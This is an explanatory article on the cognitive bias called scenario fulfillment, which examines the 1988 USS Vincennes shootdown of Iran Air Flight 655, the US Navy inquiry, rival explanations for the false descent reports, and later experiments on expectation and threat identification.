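# Scenario fulfillment: how operators fit ambiguous sensor data to an expected threat

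## The term and the 1988 shootdown it was used to explain

Scenario fulfillment is the unconscious distortion or selection of data to fit a situation the observer already believes in. The term became widely used mainly because of the US Navy inquiry into the loss of Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 that the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down over the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter, and shortly before the missile launch an operator reported that it was descending towards the ship. The ship's data tapes show that it was climbing throughout. In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, used the term to explain why the operator's report contradicted the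 tapes.

The phrase's origin is unclear. Fogarty put it in quotation marks and wrote that his opinions on the crew's psychology drew heavily on the advice of Navy medical officers. General George Crist, who had ordered the inquiry, copied a few lines of that advice into his endorsement, where scenario fulfillment appears as a "concept" that could apply to the case. Their wording makes the term sound more borrowed than new, but neither man said who used it first, and a documented use from before 1988 is hard to find.

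Scenario fulfillment is narrower than confirmation bias, the general tendency to seek, weigh or interpret evidence in favour of a belief already held. It is unconscious, and it distorts how the operator reads the data themselves. For example, an operator with ordinary confirmation bias might see that an aircraft is climbing and reason that the fighter is gaining height for its attack, whereas an operator experiencing scenario fulfillment would report that the aircraft is diving.

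Automation bias means relying on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking other evidence. The Vincennes crew did nearly the reverse with altitude, since their spoken reports departed from the computer's correct data. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if the ship's computer data had been his only source. Fogarty also mentions task fixation, which differs from scenario fulfillment in that one job absorbs a person's attention and the others go unwatched. Someone in that state can perceive everything in front of him correctly and still miss something important elsewhere.

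The hardest line to draw is the one between scenario fulfillment and a reasonable prior expectation. A crew with good grounds to fear an attack ought to begin with a higher estimate that an unknown aircraft is hostile. In the language of probability:

odds of a fighter after the evidence = odds before it × (chance of that evidence from a fighter ÷ chance of it from an airliner)

Intelligence warnings properly raise the first term on the right, but scenario fulfillment corrupts the evidence used in the second. If an operator uses "descending" as evidence when his display shows "ascending", he will get the wrong answer even if the rest of his reasoning is flawless.

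### The ship and its crew

Vincennes carried Aegis, the US Navy combat system that links a ship's radar, computers, displays and missiles. The crew operated it from the combat information center, the room where they read sensor data and directed weapons. Four large screens there showed each radar contact, or track, as a symbol with a line for its course and speed. The screens could not show altitude in real time. To find an aircraft's altitude, an operator had to select its symbol (the crew's word was "hook") and read a number from a small text display on his own console.

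Aegis could not tell an airliner from a fighter. Its radar operators could not judge the size of a contact, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his endorsement that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify aircraft types. To identify aircraft, the crew relied partly on IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. The codes come in several modes. The crew read Mode II as military, while both civil and military aircraft use Mode III. The crew also had intelligence that Iranian F-14s were using Mode II code 1100.

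Captain Will Rogers III commanded the ship. For the Gulf he had rearranged his watch team, putting an experienced officer beside him, under the radio call sign "Golf Whiskey", to follow the air picture and advise him on it. That officer also had to keep the task force commander informed by radio. A tactical action officer handled the fight against surface craft. The ship's anti-air warfare coordinator would normally have run the air side, but this arrangement left him little to do beyond operating a console, and the man in that seat on 3 July was new to the job. The two operators most important to the story were more junior. The Identification Supervisor worked the IFF equipment, and the Tactical Information Coordinator reported air contacts over the internal voice circuit that the captain's advisers listened to.

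### Reasons to expect an attack

The crew had reason to expect that an Iranian aircraft might attack them. Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980 and had begun attacking merchant ships. Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, counts 248 ships attacked between March 1984 and June 1987. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft struck the American frigate USS Stark by mistake. The Navy then revised its rules of engagement to make clear that a captain could defend his ship before being fired on. According to Rochlin (1990), in *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes*, every sailor in the Gulf still remembered the Stark vividly, and Fogarty listed the incident among the influences on Rogers's decision without feeling the need to explain why.

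More recent events also gave reason to expect an attack. On 18 April 1988, during an American strike on Iranian oil platforms, eleven Iranian F-4 fighters scrambled from Bandar Abbas, an airfield on the Strait that airliners also used. In late June Iran moved at least one F-14 there, perhaps three, and the task force warned its ships of the increased threat. F-14s then flew a patrol from the field every day up to 2 July, when the cruiser USS Halsey had to warn one away. Vincennes had never been in combat, and intelligence reports predicted more hostile activity over a 48-hour period that included the American holiday weekend of 4 July.

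It was reasonable to expect a threat, but near-certainty that a given departure was an F-14 needed much better evidence than the date and the intelligence summaries. Between 2 June and 2 July, American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. Of those challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and two were to airliners, so a crew would have learned from them that a suspicious aircraft was nearly always military. But those figures cover only the aircraft that crews chose to challenge. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's control centre in a single week that July, and ten civil flights were due out of Bandar Abbas on 3 July alone, compared with the usual one F-14 patrol a day.

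### Seven minutes

On the morning of 3 July, a helicopter from Vincennes was watching Iranian gunboats when its crew reported gunfire at 06:15 Greenwich time (09:45 at Bandar Abbas). *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history written for the Navy's historical office, describes the shots as a short burst ahead of the helicopter, probably meant as a warning. Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery went after the boats at speed and crossed into Iranian waters, against standing orders. Both ships opened fire at 06:43. The gun battle was still going on eleven minutes later, when Vincennes fired the missiles.

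Flight 655 took off for Dubai at 06:47, 27 minutes late. The cruiser's radar detected it almost at once, 47 nautical miles away and at 900 feet. An operator marked it "unknown, assumed enemy", as task force instructions required for every track coming out of Iran. The Identification Supervisor checked the airline timetable at his console but missed the flight, which was listed. Cox attributes this to the dark room, the late departure and confusion over time zones.

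At 06:49, when the aircraft was 40 miles away, Vincennes began to challenge it on the military distress frequency, and a minute later on the international civil one. The Identification Supervisor saw a Mode II reply with code 1100 on his equipment and announced a possible F-14 over the internal circuit. Several men also believed they had heard the ship's signals-intelligence room report F-14s, but the operator there denied it. Others soon dropped the word "possible". Another operator tagged the symbol on the large screen as an F-14, the Tactical Information Coordinator passed the identification to other ships, and Golf Whiskey told the task force commander that an Iranian F-14 was inbound. All this happened within about a minute. Around the same time, a round jammed in the forward gun. The tactical action officer put the ship into a hard turn at 30 knots to bring the after gun to bear, and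 books and loose equipment fell off the desks.

By 06:51 Golf Whiskey was telling headquarters that the ship intended to engage at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. Headquarters agreed, provided the ship warned the aircraft first, but could not check the identification itself. The talker on the military frequency was now addressing an "Iranian fighter", and soon an "Iranian F-14". One officer, watching the contact climb slowly through 8,000 or 9,000 feet, jumped up and told Rogers and Golf Whiskey that it was possibly a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. Crowe later noted that nobody else in the room questioned the identification.

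The aircraft reached the 20-mile mark at 06:52, and Rogers held his fire because his operators had detected none of the radar emissions that a fighter might give off. He ordered his crew to illuminate the contact with fire-control radar instead, and no reply came over the radio. The data tapes show, however, that the system did not assign a fire-control radar to the contact until after he had turned the firing key.

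The crew gave that silence a lot of weight, but an airliner was roughly as likely to stay silent as an attacker, so under the formula above it should have barely changed the odds. The task force's briefing told arriving ships that neither Iranians nor airliners would answer on the military frequency. The flight's pilot was busy with his climb and with air traffic control, and Fogarty thought he was probably not listening to the civil distress frequency. The warnings also identified their target by course and speed, which did not make clear which aircraft was being warned. Even if the fire-control radar had come on in time, the airliner would probably not have reacted, since airliners do not normally carry equipment to detect such radar.

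At 06:53 the aircraft passed 11,000 feet, some 15 miles out. Fogarty found that the range and altitude passed to the captain were correct until about 06:53:45. Then the Tactical Information Coordinator began to report that the altitude was falling. He testified that he took every open spot on the circuit to make sure the men around the captain had not forgotten the incoming aircraft, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05, some 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of descent. The missile operator had pressed the button more than twenty times to request a guidance radar while the anti-air warfare coordinator hit wrong buttons and failed to complete the authorization. Two missiles left the ship at 06:54:22. The first struck 21 seconds later, when the airliner was eight miles away, at 13,500 feet and inside its assigned airway.

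Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between first learning of a possible air threat and deciding to fire. He spent much of that time on the gunboats, and his own screen stayed on them. If task fixation describes anyone in the room, it fits the captain better than the Tactical Information Coordinator, who thought of little except the aircraft.

The US Department of Defense report lists sixteen considerations behind the decision. Many would have been equally true of an airliner: the aircraft had left a shared airfield, was heading towards the ship, did not answer and could not be seen. Two that seemed to distinguish it as a fighter, the Mode II code and the descent, were false. The code bore on the aircraft's identity, and the descent on its pilot's intent. Intent mattered because the rules of engagement allowed fire at an unidentified aircraft only if it showed hostile intent or committed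 a hostile act.

### How the false Mode II reading probably arose

Flight 655 sent only Mode III, code 6760, from take-off to impact. The data tapes contain no other reply from it, and the manufacturer had never delivered an Airbus with Mode II equipment. Yet the Identification Supervisor very likely saw a Mode II reply on his display. Fogarty attributes this to a quirk of the equipment.

The ship had two ways of reading IFF. Aegis queried aircraft automatically and attached each reply to a numbered track. The Identification Supervisor also had a separate box, the remote control indicator, which displayed any replies from a chosen area. The operator set that area with a range gate, which admitted only replies from a certain distance. Replies on the box were not always attached to a track in the main system, so the operator had to decide which aircraft had sent them.

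When Flight 655 appeared over the runway, the Identification Supervisor hooked its symbol, which placed the gate over Bandar Abbas. He left the symbol hooked for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved with the aircraft, but the gate stayed over Bandar Abbas because he would have had to shift it by hand. At the speeds the radar recorded, the airliner would have flown six to eight miles in that time, so he was now monitoring signals from the airfield while believing that he was monitoring the aircraft.

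A reply from a parked aircraft should not normally have reached a ship more than 40 miles away. But that morning the air over the Gulf formed a duct, a layer near the surface that traps radio waves and carries them well beyond their usual range. According to weather data, the top of one such layer was at about 485 feet. A military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, which could equally have been an F-14, an F-4 or a C-130 transport, could have answered the ship's query in Mode II, and the box would have displayed the answer as though it came from the hooked track.

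Fogarty presents the misplaced gate as a finding from the data, but says only that the aircraft on the ground "could have" produced the signal. Nobody identified the source. The account does fit what is known, since the signal appeared once or perhaps twice early in the flight, and the Tactical Information Coordinator got only Mode III when he queried the track again after the F-14 report. Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III, so the second result did not rule out a fighter. It did remove the only evidence that had pointed to an F-14 in particular, yet the F-14 label stayed on the screen.

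Scenario fulfillment isn't needed to explain any of this, since an operator with no expectations could also have forgotten to move the gate. If a bias was involved, taking the reading at face value looks more like automation bias. But the error supplied the scenario, because from 06:50 the men at the consoles had a named threat and a code to support it. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look for a way to make the gate follow the hooked track.

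### The medical advice and the diagnosis

Fogarty's team flew to Bahrain, interviewed the crews and held formal hearings from 13 to 19 July, while a naval laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, extracted the ship's data tapes. The tapes had recorded the aircraft's track second by second and most of the operators' button presses. They showed that men had testified in good faith to figures their consoles had not displayed at the time. Unable to reconcile the testimony with the tapes, Fogarty asked for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who reached Bahrain after the hearings had closed. He asked them whether the situation aboard had affected the crew's ability to perceive and relay the data in front of them, and their answer also concerned perception under pressure.

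Drawing on their advice, Fogarty gave the opinion that stress, task fixation and unconscious distortion of data "may have played a major ...". He wrote that the Tactical Information Coordinator and the Identification Supervisor became convinced, after the Mode II report, that the track was an F-14. From then on, the coordinator "appears to have distorted data flow in an unconscious attempt" to make the evidence match a "preconceived scenario". Later retellings tend to drop the qualifiers "may have" and "appears to have". Elsewhere in the report, Fogarty allows that the coordinator may simply have misread his display, or that listeners may have mistaken the ranges he reported for altitudes.

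Crist more firmly supported the medical explanation. The Tactical Information Coordinator had a display in front of him showing a steady climb, so Crist saw no logical explanation for his reports and considered the medical one the most reasonable available. As he quotes them, the experts reasoned that a man who has no doubt that an F-14 is coming at him and ignoring every warning may "reject incongruent data" and misperceive things in a way that keeps the story consistent. They attributed this to fatigue, combat and tension. Their account describes how such an error could happen, but they gave it after the event and had not been in the room, and stress alone does not predict which way an error will go. Rochlin objected that stress contributed to the disaster but explained nothing about it, and Dotterway also argued that the inquiry had given stress too much weight.

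In the US Department of Defense report, Fogarty applies the phrase only to the Tactical Information Coordinator. His description of the others is closer to misplaced trust. The Tactical Information Coordinator thought the anti-air warfare coordinator was weak and inexperienced, so he stepped in to compensate, and everyone accepted his reports. Golf Whiskey had his own display, and a glance at it would have shown that the aircraft was climbing, but he did not look. He told the inquiry that he had no reason to doubt men he knew to be reliable. Later accounts have extended the term well beyond Fogarty's opinions. According to a 2006 version of the Wikipedia article on the flight, the US government told the BBC in a written answer in 2002 that scenario fulfillment may have affected 18 of the crew at once.

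Fogarty's superiors also disagreed about how much the descent reports mattered. Crist thought the last report, as Golf Whiskey relayed it to the captain, may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that altitude would have been decisive either way with so little time left, and he called the misreading the most puzzling mistake of the incident. He noted that three other men on watch had supported the Tactical Information Coordinator's belief that the aircraft was descending, though it was not clear that they had reached it independently.

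## Does the record of the case support the diagnosis?

The data tapes show that Flight 655 never descended before the missile hit it, but not why men aboard Vincennes thought it had. The US Department of Defense report compares the crew's recollections with the tapes minute by minute.

| Distance from the ship | Recorded by the ship's system | Recalled by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| 25 miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet (a radar tracker) |
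| 22 miles | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet (another operator) |
| 15 miles | 11,000 feet, about 375 knots | 11,000 feet (Tactical Information Coordinator); 7,700 feet (an air controller); 7,800 feet at 450 knots (the talker on the civil distress frequency) |
| Shortly before launch | 12,000 feet, climbing, 380 knots | 7,800 feet, descending, 445 knots (Identification Supervisor) |
| 10 miles, at launch | 12,950 feet, 385 knots | 10,000 feet, descending (Tactical Information Coordinator); 7,800 feet (the radar tracker) |

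Scenario fulfillment should produce errors that make a contact look more like an attacking fighter. The mistaken belief that the airliner was descending fits, and so do the recalled speeds, which exceeded its actual maximum of 385 knots. Other errors don't fit. The men remembered the aircraft as higher than it was at 25 and 22 miles. Several also remembered its Mode III code as 6675 instead of 6760, which didn't make it seem more threatening. Fogarty attributed the code error to imperfect recall.

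The timing also fits the diagnosis poorly. The crew had labelled the contact an F-14 by 06:50, yet the altitudes reaching the captain stayed correct until about 06:53:45. If the Tactical Information Coordinator's conviction distorted what he read, the distortion began more than three minutes after the contact was labelled. The delay could reflect growing strain as the aircraft came closer, but there are simpler explanations for a late error.

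### Range read as altitude

Fogarty himself allowed that the Tactical Information Coordinator or his listeners may have confused range with altitude. The figures fit that explanation better than he pointed out. The coordinator recalled no change in altitude between 15 and 11 miles, and after that he reported at every mile. Crowe's endorsement places the reports of descent at 11, possibly 10, and 9 miles. Crist says they described a fall of 1,000 feet per mile, which is what listeners would hear if they took ranges in miles for altitudes in thousands of feet.

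If he read the range in miles as an altitude in thousands of feet, the aircraft would seem to descend at exactly that rate, because 11 miles becomes 11,000 feet and 10 miles becomes 10,000. The altitude he remembered from 15 miles was also 11,000 feet, so switching from altitude to range would have caused no sudden jump for anyone to notice. The range of an approaching aircraft always falls, so this mistake produces a false descent whatever the operator expects.

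This reconstruction rests on a few remembered numbers. The coordinator also testified that he had reported a falling altitude, which counts against the version in which only his listeners were confused. If he swapped the numbers, expectation may still have played a part, because a man waiting for an attack has little reason to question a falling altitude. But saying that he failed to check a misreading is a weaker claim than saying that his mind distorted the data. A swap also doesn't explain where 7,800 feet and 445 knots came from.

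### Memories from after the hit

The figure of 7,800 feet was probably the airliner's altitude after it was hit. An air controller remembered recording that altitude on his console, with a range of six miles, at the moment of impact. Fogarty matched the figure to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile struck, as the plane fell towards the sea. Two other men remembered 7,000 feet and six miles at impact, when the aircraft was at 13,500 feet and eight miles away. They may also have been remembering readings from after the impact.

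Different men also reported 7,800 feet at different distances, one at 15 miles, another at 10 and the air controller at 6. An aircraft in a steady dive could not have been at the same altitude at all three. It looks more like a single number spread through the crew. The ship's message that evening, three days before Fogarty's team began its interviews, gave the altitude as 7,800 feet and descending, and the speed as 445 knots (about 512 miles per hour). Crowe's first public account similarly described an aircraft diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet and at more than 500 miles per hour, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* (1988).

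Memory was unreliable even among men who did not report a dive. The frigate USS Sides was tracking the same aircraft from about 18 miles away. One crew member remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet and another remembered it at 480 knots, but the tapes show 2,500 feet and 232 knots at that point. The investigators had to estimate which moment each man meant.

Still, late memories can't explain everything. The captain, his adviser and others testified that they heard about a descent before the missiles left. We can't check whether they remembered the sequence correctly. Roberts (1992), in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, notes that the ship recorded its radio circuits but not its internal voice communications. The tapes therefore preserve the altitude on the Tactical Information Coordinator's display, but the words that scenario fulfillment was meant to explain are known only from testimony.

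### The reused track number

Captain Rogers has argued that the descending aircraft his men saw was real but was not Flight 655. Ships in the Gulf shared radar contacts over a data link, on which each contact had a four-digit track number. Vincennes first labelled Flight 655 as 4474. Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131, and the computer on Vincennes matched the two tracks, adopted 4131 and released 4474. Dotterway says that operators received no alert when a track number changed in this way. At 06:51 the British warship HMS Manchester began using 4474 on the link for a friendly strike aircraft above the Gulf of Oman.

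The tapes confirm this much. They also show that in the next minute one operator on Vincennes selected track number 4474 for five seconds and would have seen an aircraft 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Rogers says that when Flight 655 was 20 miles out he asked what 4474 was doing, and that someone told him it was descending at 459 knots. According to Dotterway, the distant aircraft was an American A-6 attack plane, and an operator had typed the old track number when he should have selected the symbol on his screen.

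The inquiry's finding that no track crossover occurred does not refute this, because Fogarty meant that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131 on the link, and Rogers's argument concerns 4474. The best evidence for Rogers is that two men recalled speeds of 445 and 450 knots. Both are within three knots of the distant aircraft's speed and at least 60 knots above the highest speed the airliner reached.

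The timing is much less favourable. The ship's system dropped 4474 forty seconds after the operator selected it. Even if he selected it at the end of the minute, the number was gone by about the time the Tactical Information Coordinator first reported a descent. The coordinator also remembered the number changing to 4131 while the aircraft was still more than 30 miles away. The five-second selection does not show whether the distant aircraft was descending, and Dotterway relied on Rogers for that.

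She also tried to find the second aircraft statistically. She plotted 18 recollections of altitude from the inquiry against time. Together they suggested a descent only loosely, with a correlation of −0.49 (at −1, every point would lie on one falling line). She then removed seven recollections that roughly agreed with the tapes and two that seemed out of place. The correlation among the remaining nine strengthened to −0.84, and she concluded that those men had probably been looking at the A-6. But removing the accurate memories was bound to make the rest look more like a dive. Some of the nine may also describe the airliner falling after it was hit. One of the nine came from a radar operator whose console had no altitude display, and who said only that he had heard about a drop.

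The people who argue for the track-number explanation are not independent. Dotterway interviewed Rogers several times, and he reviewed her summary of his position. Roberts supervised Dotterway's thesis. Cox repeats Rogers's question and the answer as fact. Roberts, however, doubts that anyone will ever know for certain. In a later article, *The Vincennes incident*, she and Dotterway call the mix-up only "one possible explanation".

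The reused number could explain the remembered speeds. It might also explain an early false alarm. The radar tracker said that when the aircraft was between 25 and 20 miles away, he had announced a descent over another circuit without giving a track number. But the reused number poorly explains the Tactical Information Coordinator's reports in the last half minute. A swap of range and altitude explains them better.

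### From one console to the captain

Rogers asked the Navy's doctors how five men at five consoles could all have seen something that was not in the data. Roberts, drawing on Rogers's memoir, relates that a medical team that spent three days with the crew thought it "highly implausible" that five or more people would misperceive their displays in the same way. The team left on 7 August, ten days after Fogarty had signed his report. Its objection is strong against a mass delusion, but Fogarty had applied scenario fulfillment to only one man. The others could have repeated what they heard, as the radar operator with no altitude display must have done.

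A spoken error could spread easily in the room. So many stations had joined the main internal circuit that its quality suffered, and the crew had to keep switching between two channels. The men did not always follow the procedure for calling a particular station, so a report could reach everyone without anyone being responsible for answering it. The anti-air warfare coordinator would normally have checked it, but he was inexperienced, and Rochlin describes leadership of the air side as having fallen by default to the more junior Tactical Information Coordinator, who was making the reports.

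Golf Whiskey took the reports on trust and told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything". Rogers in turn trusted Golf Whiskey, and routinely left the altitude readouts to men better trained to read them. The large screens did not show altitude, so they could not alert either man. Crowe wanted the Navy to consider adding a simple "ascending" or "descending" label.

All of this could have happened even if only the first man distorted anything. The others were relying on a colleague, as a watch team must. Crowe argued that nobody can double-check every report in the heat of battle, but he thought Golf Whiskey or the anti-air warfare coordinator should confirm reports that "change conditions just as the Captain is approaching the firing point".

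### Would correct information have changed the outcome?

That advice fits poorly with Crowe's main conclusion that the errors probably made no difference. Without the false Mode II reading, he reasoned, Flight 655 would have kept the "assumed enemy" label that every track out of Iran received, and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. An attacker could use a civil code or none, as Iranian F-4s had done on 18 April. Even at 13,000 feet, an aircraft nine miles away could still have descended to attack.

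If Crowe was right, scenario fulfillment explains a false report but not the shootdown. Much of the crew's expectation would then have come from a written rule, so an unconscious process isn't needed to explain that part. Crist disapproved of that rule and said he would have it corrected.

But the rules of engagement required hostile intent before Rogers could fire on an assumed enemy, and Fogarty wrote that altitude was one of the most useful ways to establish that an aircraft had none. Rogers had also held his fire at 20 miles because evidence was missing. A firm report that the aircraft was climbing through 12,000 feet might have led him to wait longer, though he had less than a minute left and most of the other warning signs would have remained. Crowe's argument makes it doubtful that the false report of a descent was decisive, but the report may still have contributed to the decision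 to fire.

### The psychologists and the wider system

On 6 October 1988, five psychologists testified to a panel of the House Armed Services Committee for the American Psychological Association. According to Roberts, they based their conclusions on Fogarty's report and its endorsements. They told Congress that predictable failings of judgment under stress, made worse by complex technology, had "clearly contributed" to the shootdown, where Fogarty had written "may have". The hearing added expert interpretation but no new evidence about the crew, and Roberts uses it to show how a guess came to be treated as a finding. She cites a 1992 paper by the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleague Zsambok as one of the later studies that used the case as an example of decisions under stress.

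The panel put only part of the blame on the operators. Rochlin reports that its members also criticized the habit of attributing every such disaster to operator error, and that one of them compared the Vincennes to the "glass cockpit" of a highly automated aircraft. He complains that neither Congress nor the Navy showed any interest in following this up.

Rochlin's own criticism begins with the inquiry's purpose. Naval tradition holds the captain responsible for everything aboard, so the investigators concentrated on whether Rogers had acted reasonably on the information he had. Rochlin thinks they should have asked why that information was so far from reality. He distinguishes control, which depends on a model that already covers whatever may happen, from management, in which people expect uncertainty and correct their model as they go. In his view, modern weapons systems push crews towards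 control and link crews so tightly that local mistakes spread.

This describes well how the false altitude went from one console to the firing decision in under half a minute. It explains less about how the false altitude arose, because a tightly linked system will pass on a swapped number as readily as a distorted perception. Fogarty also gave some attention to organization. He recommended strengthening the anti-air warfare coordinator's position and taking the radio duty away from Golf Whiskey.

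### The view from USS Sides

Rochlin's most striking evidence is a comparison with Sides, a less advanced ship whose captain, David Carlson, decided that the aircraft was no threat. His crew had heard Vincennes call it an F-14 over the radio and had also locked a fire-control radar on it. Carlson noted its altitude of 11,000 feet and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane in the west. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study*, Carlson thought the supposed F-14 had not behaved like a combat aircraft. Two of his men remembered recognizing it as a regular pilgrim flight and telling the ship's tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing this.

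Vincennes and Sides were in different situations, although Rochlin writes that they faced "precisely the same circumstances". Flight 655 was heading towards Vincennes, but it was crossing the path of Sides and would pass her at a distance. Vincennes was also fighting gunboats at the time, while Sides was not. The flight's course was one of Carlson's reasons for dismissing it as a threat, along with the absence of radar emissions, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, and precedent. He gave these reasons after he knew that the aircraft was an airliner.

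The comparison shows that the radar picture supported a correct judgment, and that hearing "F-14" was not enough to make a trained crew report a dive. But the aircraft was not coming straight at Carlson's men, and they might have performed differently if it had been. Their judgment didn't help Vincennes because, Cox writes, Carlson assumed the Aegis cruiser had a better picture than he did and kept his assessment to himself.

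### What one case can show

The investigators could reconstruct what most console operators had selected, but they could not extract data from the displays used by Rogers, Golf Whiskey and the tactical action officer. The claim that Golf Whiskey never checked the altitude rests on his testimony and Crist's reading of it. Nobody can tell whether Rogers glanced at a readout, or whether one of the three called up track 4474 and saw the wrong aircraft.

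Even with better data, a single shootdown can't show whether an operator's mistake was scenario fulfillment or a simple slip with numbers. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know whether the same operator, under the same pressure, would have made the same mistake while expecting an airliner. Researchers can make that comparison in an experiment.

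## Experiments on expectation and threat identification

To test whether expectation has misled an operator, an experimenter needs a standard for what the operator should have concluded. The odds formula provides one. In an invented example, a crew puts the odds that an unknown aircraft is hostile at 1 to 4 (20%). The crew then receives a military transponder code, which is ten times as likely to come from a hostile aircraft as from an airliner, so the odds rise to 2.5 to 1 (71%). The aircraft then climbs. If an attacker is only a fifth as likely as an airliner to climb, the odds fall to 0.5 to 1 (33%). But if an operator misreads the climb as a descent, and an attacker is five times as likely as an airliner to descend, the odds rise to 12.5 to 1 (93%).

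An operator can also see the climb correctly but give it too little weight, which is confirmation bias. If he multiplies the odds by 0.8 instead of 0.2, he ends at 2 to 1 (67%). This error does much less damage here than the misreading that scenario fulfillment describes.

Two officers who see the same cues in different orders should reach the same odds that an aircraft is hostile, provided the cues are independent. Cues are independent if, among hostile aircraft and likewise among airliners, knowing one cue does not help predict the other. Multiplying the odds by 10 and then by 0.2 gives the same result as multiplying by 0.2 and then by 10. The exception is when the order is itself evidence, as when an aircraft turns away just after a warning.

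### Underweighting and misreading

In *Expert decision-making in evolving situations*, Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989) asked pairs of US Army intelligence analysts which of three routes an enemy would use to attack, and how confident they were from 0 to 100. The analysts then received three rounds of 15 reports. In each round, three reports supported one of the two most likely routes, three supported the other, and nine were neutral. Confidence was generally high and tended to rise, whichever route the analysts had first chosen. Some of that rise could have been reasonable, because no reports supported the third route, which should therefore have looked less likely. But the reports gave the analysts little reason to favour their first choice more strongly over its main rival.

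Afterwards the analysts rated how much each of the 45 reports supported or contradicted their choice. They usually recognized when a report contradicted it, but gave such reports less weight than supporting ones. They often called contradicting reports neutral, and sometimes decided that the enemy had planted them.

*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes a follow-up experiment designed to distinguish giving evidence too little weight from misreading it. The participants were 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. They judged three explanations for the 1989 explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa: a crewman had rammed the powder bags too hard, friction had caused a spark, or the gun captain had planted a device. They read 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the explanations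 after each round. They also rated how strongly each piece supported or contradicted each explanation.

Of 984 ratings of evidence that the researchers thought bore on an explanation, only 14 (1.4%) pointed in the opposite direction from the researchers' own, but participants often underweighted evidence. The more confident they were in an explanation, the more favourably they rated later evidence about it, with a correlation of 0.39 excluding those 14 reversed ratings.

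The few reversals are consistent with some scenario fulfillment. Thirteen came after the first round, and 11 of those concerned the participant's currently preferred explanation. Nine of the 11 made the evidence look more favourable than it was. But both reversals about other explanations did too, and there were too few reversals to show that preference caused the distortion. The researchers expected neutral evidence to give people more freedom to see what they wanted. Participants read support or contradiction into it 247 times out of 3,336, but they did not interpret it significantly more favourably for their preferred explanation.

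Even the correlation could have arisen without participants' early judgments affecting their later ones. Cheikes and colleagues did not assign beliefs at random, so someone who already knew a lot about unstable gunpowder might have rated both early and late evidence of an accident as strong. Participants also had up to two hours with written paragraphs, so their task was much more like an intelligence analyst's work than like reading a number off a console in a gun battle.

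### When order changes the answer

Officers who operate the Patriot, the US Army's air defence missile system, have a task closer to the one aboard Vincennes. In *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence* (1995), Adelman and Bresnick tested Patriot officers in simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas. Under certain conditions, the order of the same information affected how the officers identified aircraft and their decisions about engaging them.

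People may give too much weight to early information (a primacy effect) or to late information (a recency effect). In *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing of Patriot Air Defense Officers*, Adelman argues that people keep their first impression if they can explain away the latest cue, and that otherwise the latest cue dominates. He reports evidence that both individual officers and two-person teams reinterpret cues in this way.

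The invented numbers illustrate how this could work. An officer who receives the military code first, and then sees a climb, might decide that a fighter is gaining height for its attack. If he therefore ignores the climb, his odds that the aircraft is hostile stay at 2.5 to 1. An officer who sees the climb first has no fighter in mind, so he has no reason to explain the climb away. He lowers the odds to 0.05 to 1, and the code then raises them only to 0.5 to 1. The first officer thinks the aircraft is probably hostile and the second thinks it probably isn't, although both read the same two cues correctly.

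Perrin and colleagues (2001), in *Information Order and Outcome Framing*, tested experienced US Navy officers on a simulation of a ship's defensive systems. They too found a significant order effect, but they found no effect from describing outcomes differently and only a minor effect from task load. The task load result only weakly supports blaming workload, though a busy simulator is much less stressful than combat. They also acknowledged that the officers might have been matching what they saw to familiar patterns, which can alter what people remember of the evidence.

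Results differ on whether earlier or later information usually has more influence. Cheikes and colleagues saw signs of primacy, whereas much of the earlier research had found recency. They suggest the earlier experiments used too few pieces of evidence, sometimes only two. But their evidence for primacy was weak. Participants' confidence varied widely, and they often interpreted the evidence differently from the researchers, so some who kept their first opinion may have been justified given how they interpreted it.

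### Failing to notice

Expectation can also stop people from noticing something at all. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) pooled 25 simulator studies in which pilots met unexpected events, such as another aircraft on the runway or a warning light. Pilots missed 48% of the first surprises in an experiment, compared with 29% of later ones, when they had some reason to expect trouble.

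The difference came entirely from events outside the window, where the miss rate fell from 50% to 23%. For events on the cockpit instruments, it was 41% in both cases. Displays that drew pilots' eyes down into the cockpit may account for some of the missed outside events. The instrument result matters for a combat information center, where nearly all the evidence is on screens. It suggests that experienced people often miss what their instruments show even when an earlier surprise has alerted them. Missing a reading is different from reversing it, but an operator who has missed the latest altitude may guess it.

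### The Navy's programme and its displays

The Navy set up a research programme called TADMUS (Tactical Decision Making Under Stress) in response to the Vincennes shootdown. Its researchers studied how stress affects decisions in a combat information center and developed displays and training to reduce errors.

Researchers began by watching experienced teams work through simulated missions with existing equipment. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) lists the errors those teams made. Some officers kept their first assessment of a threat through the whole scenario, regardless of new information. Others judged a contact by old intelligence or by what similar contacts had done. Officers also mixed up track numbers, recalling 7003 as 7033, and remembered aircraft as descending when they were climbing.

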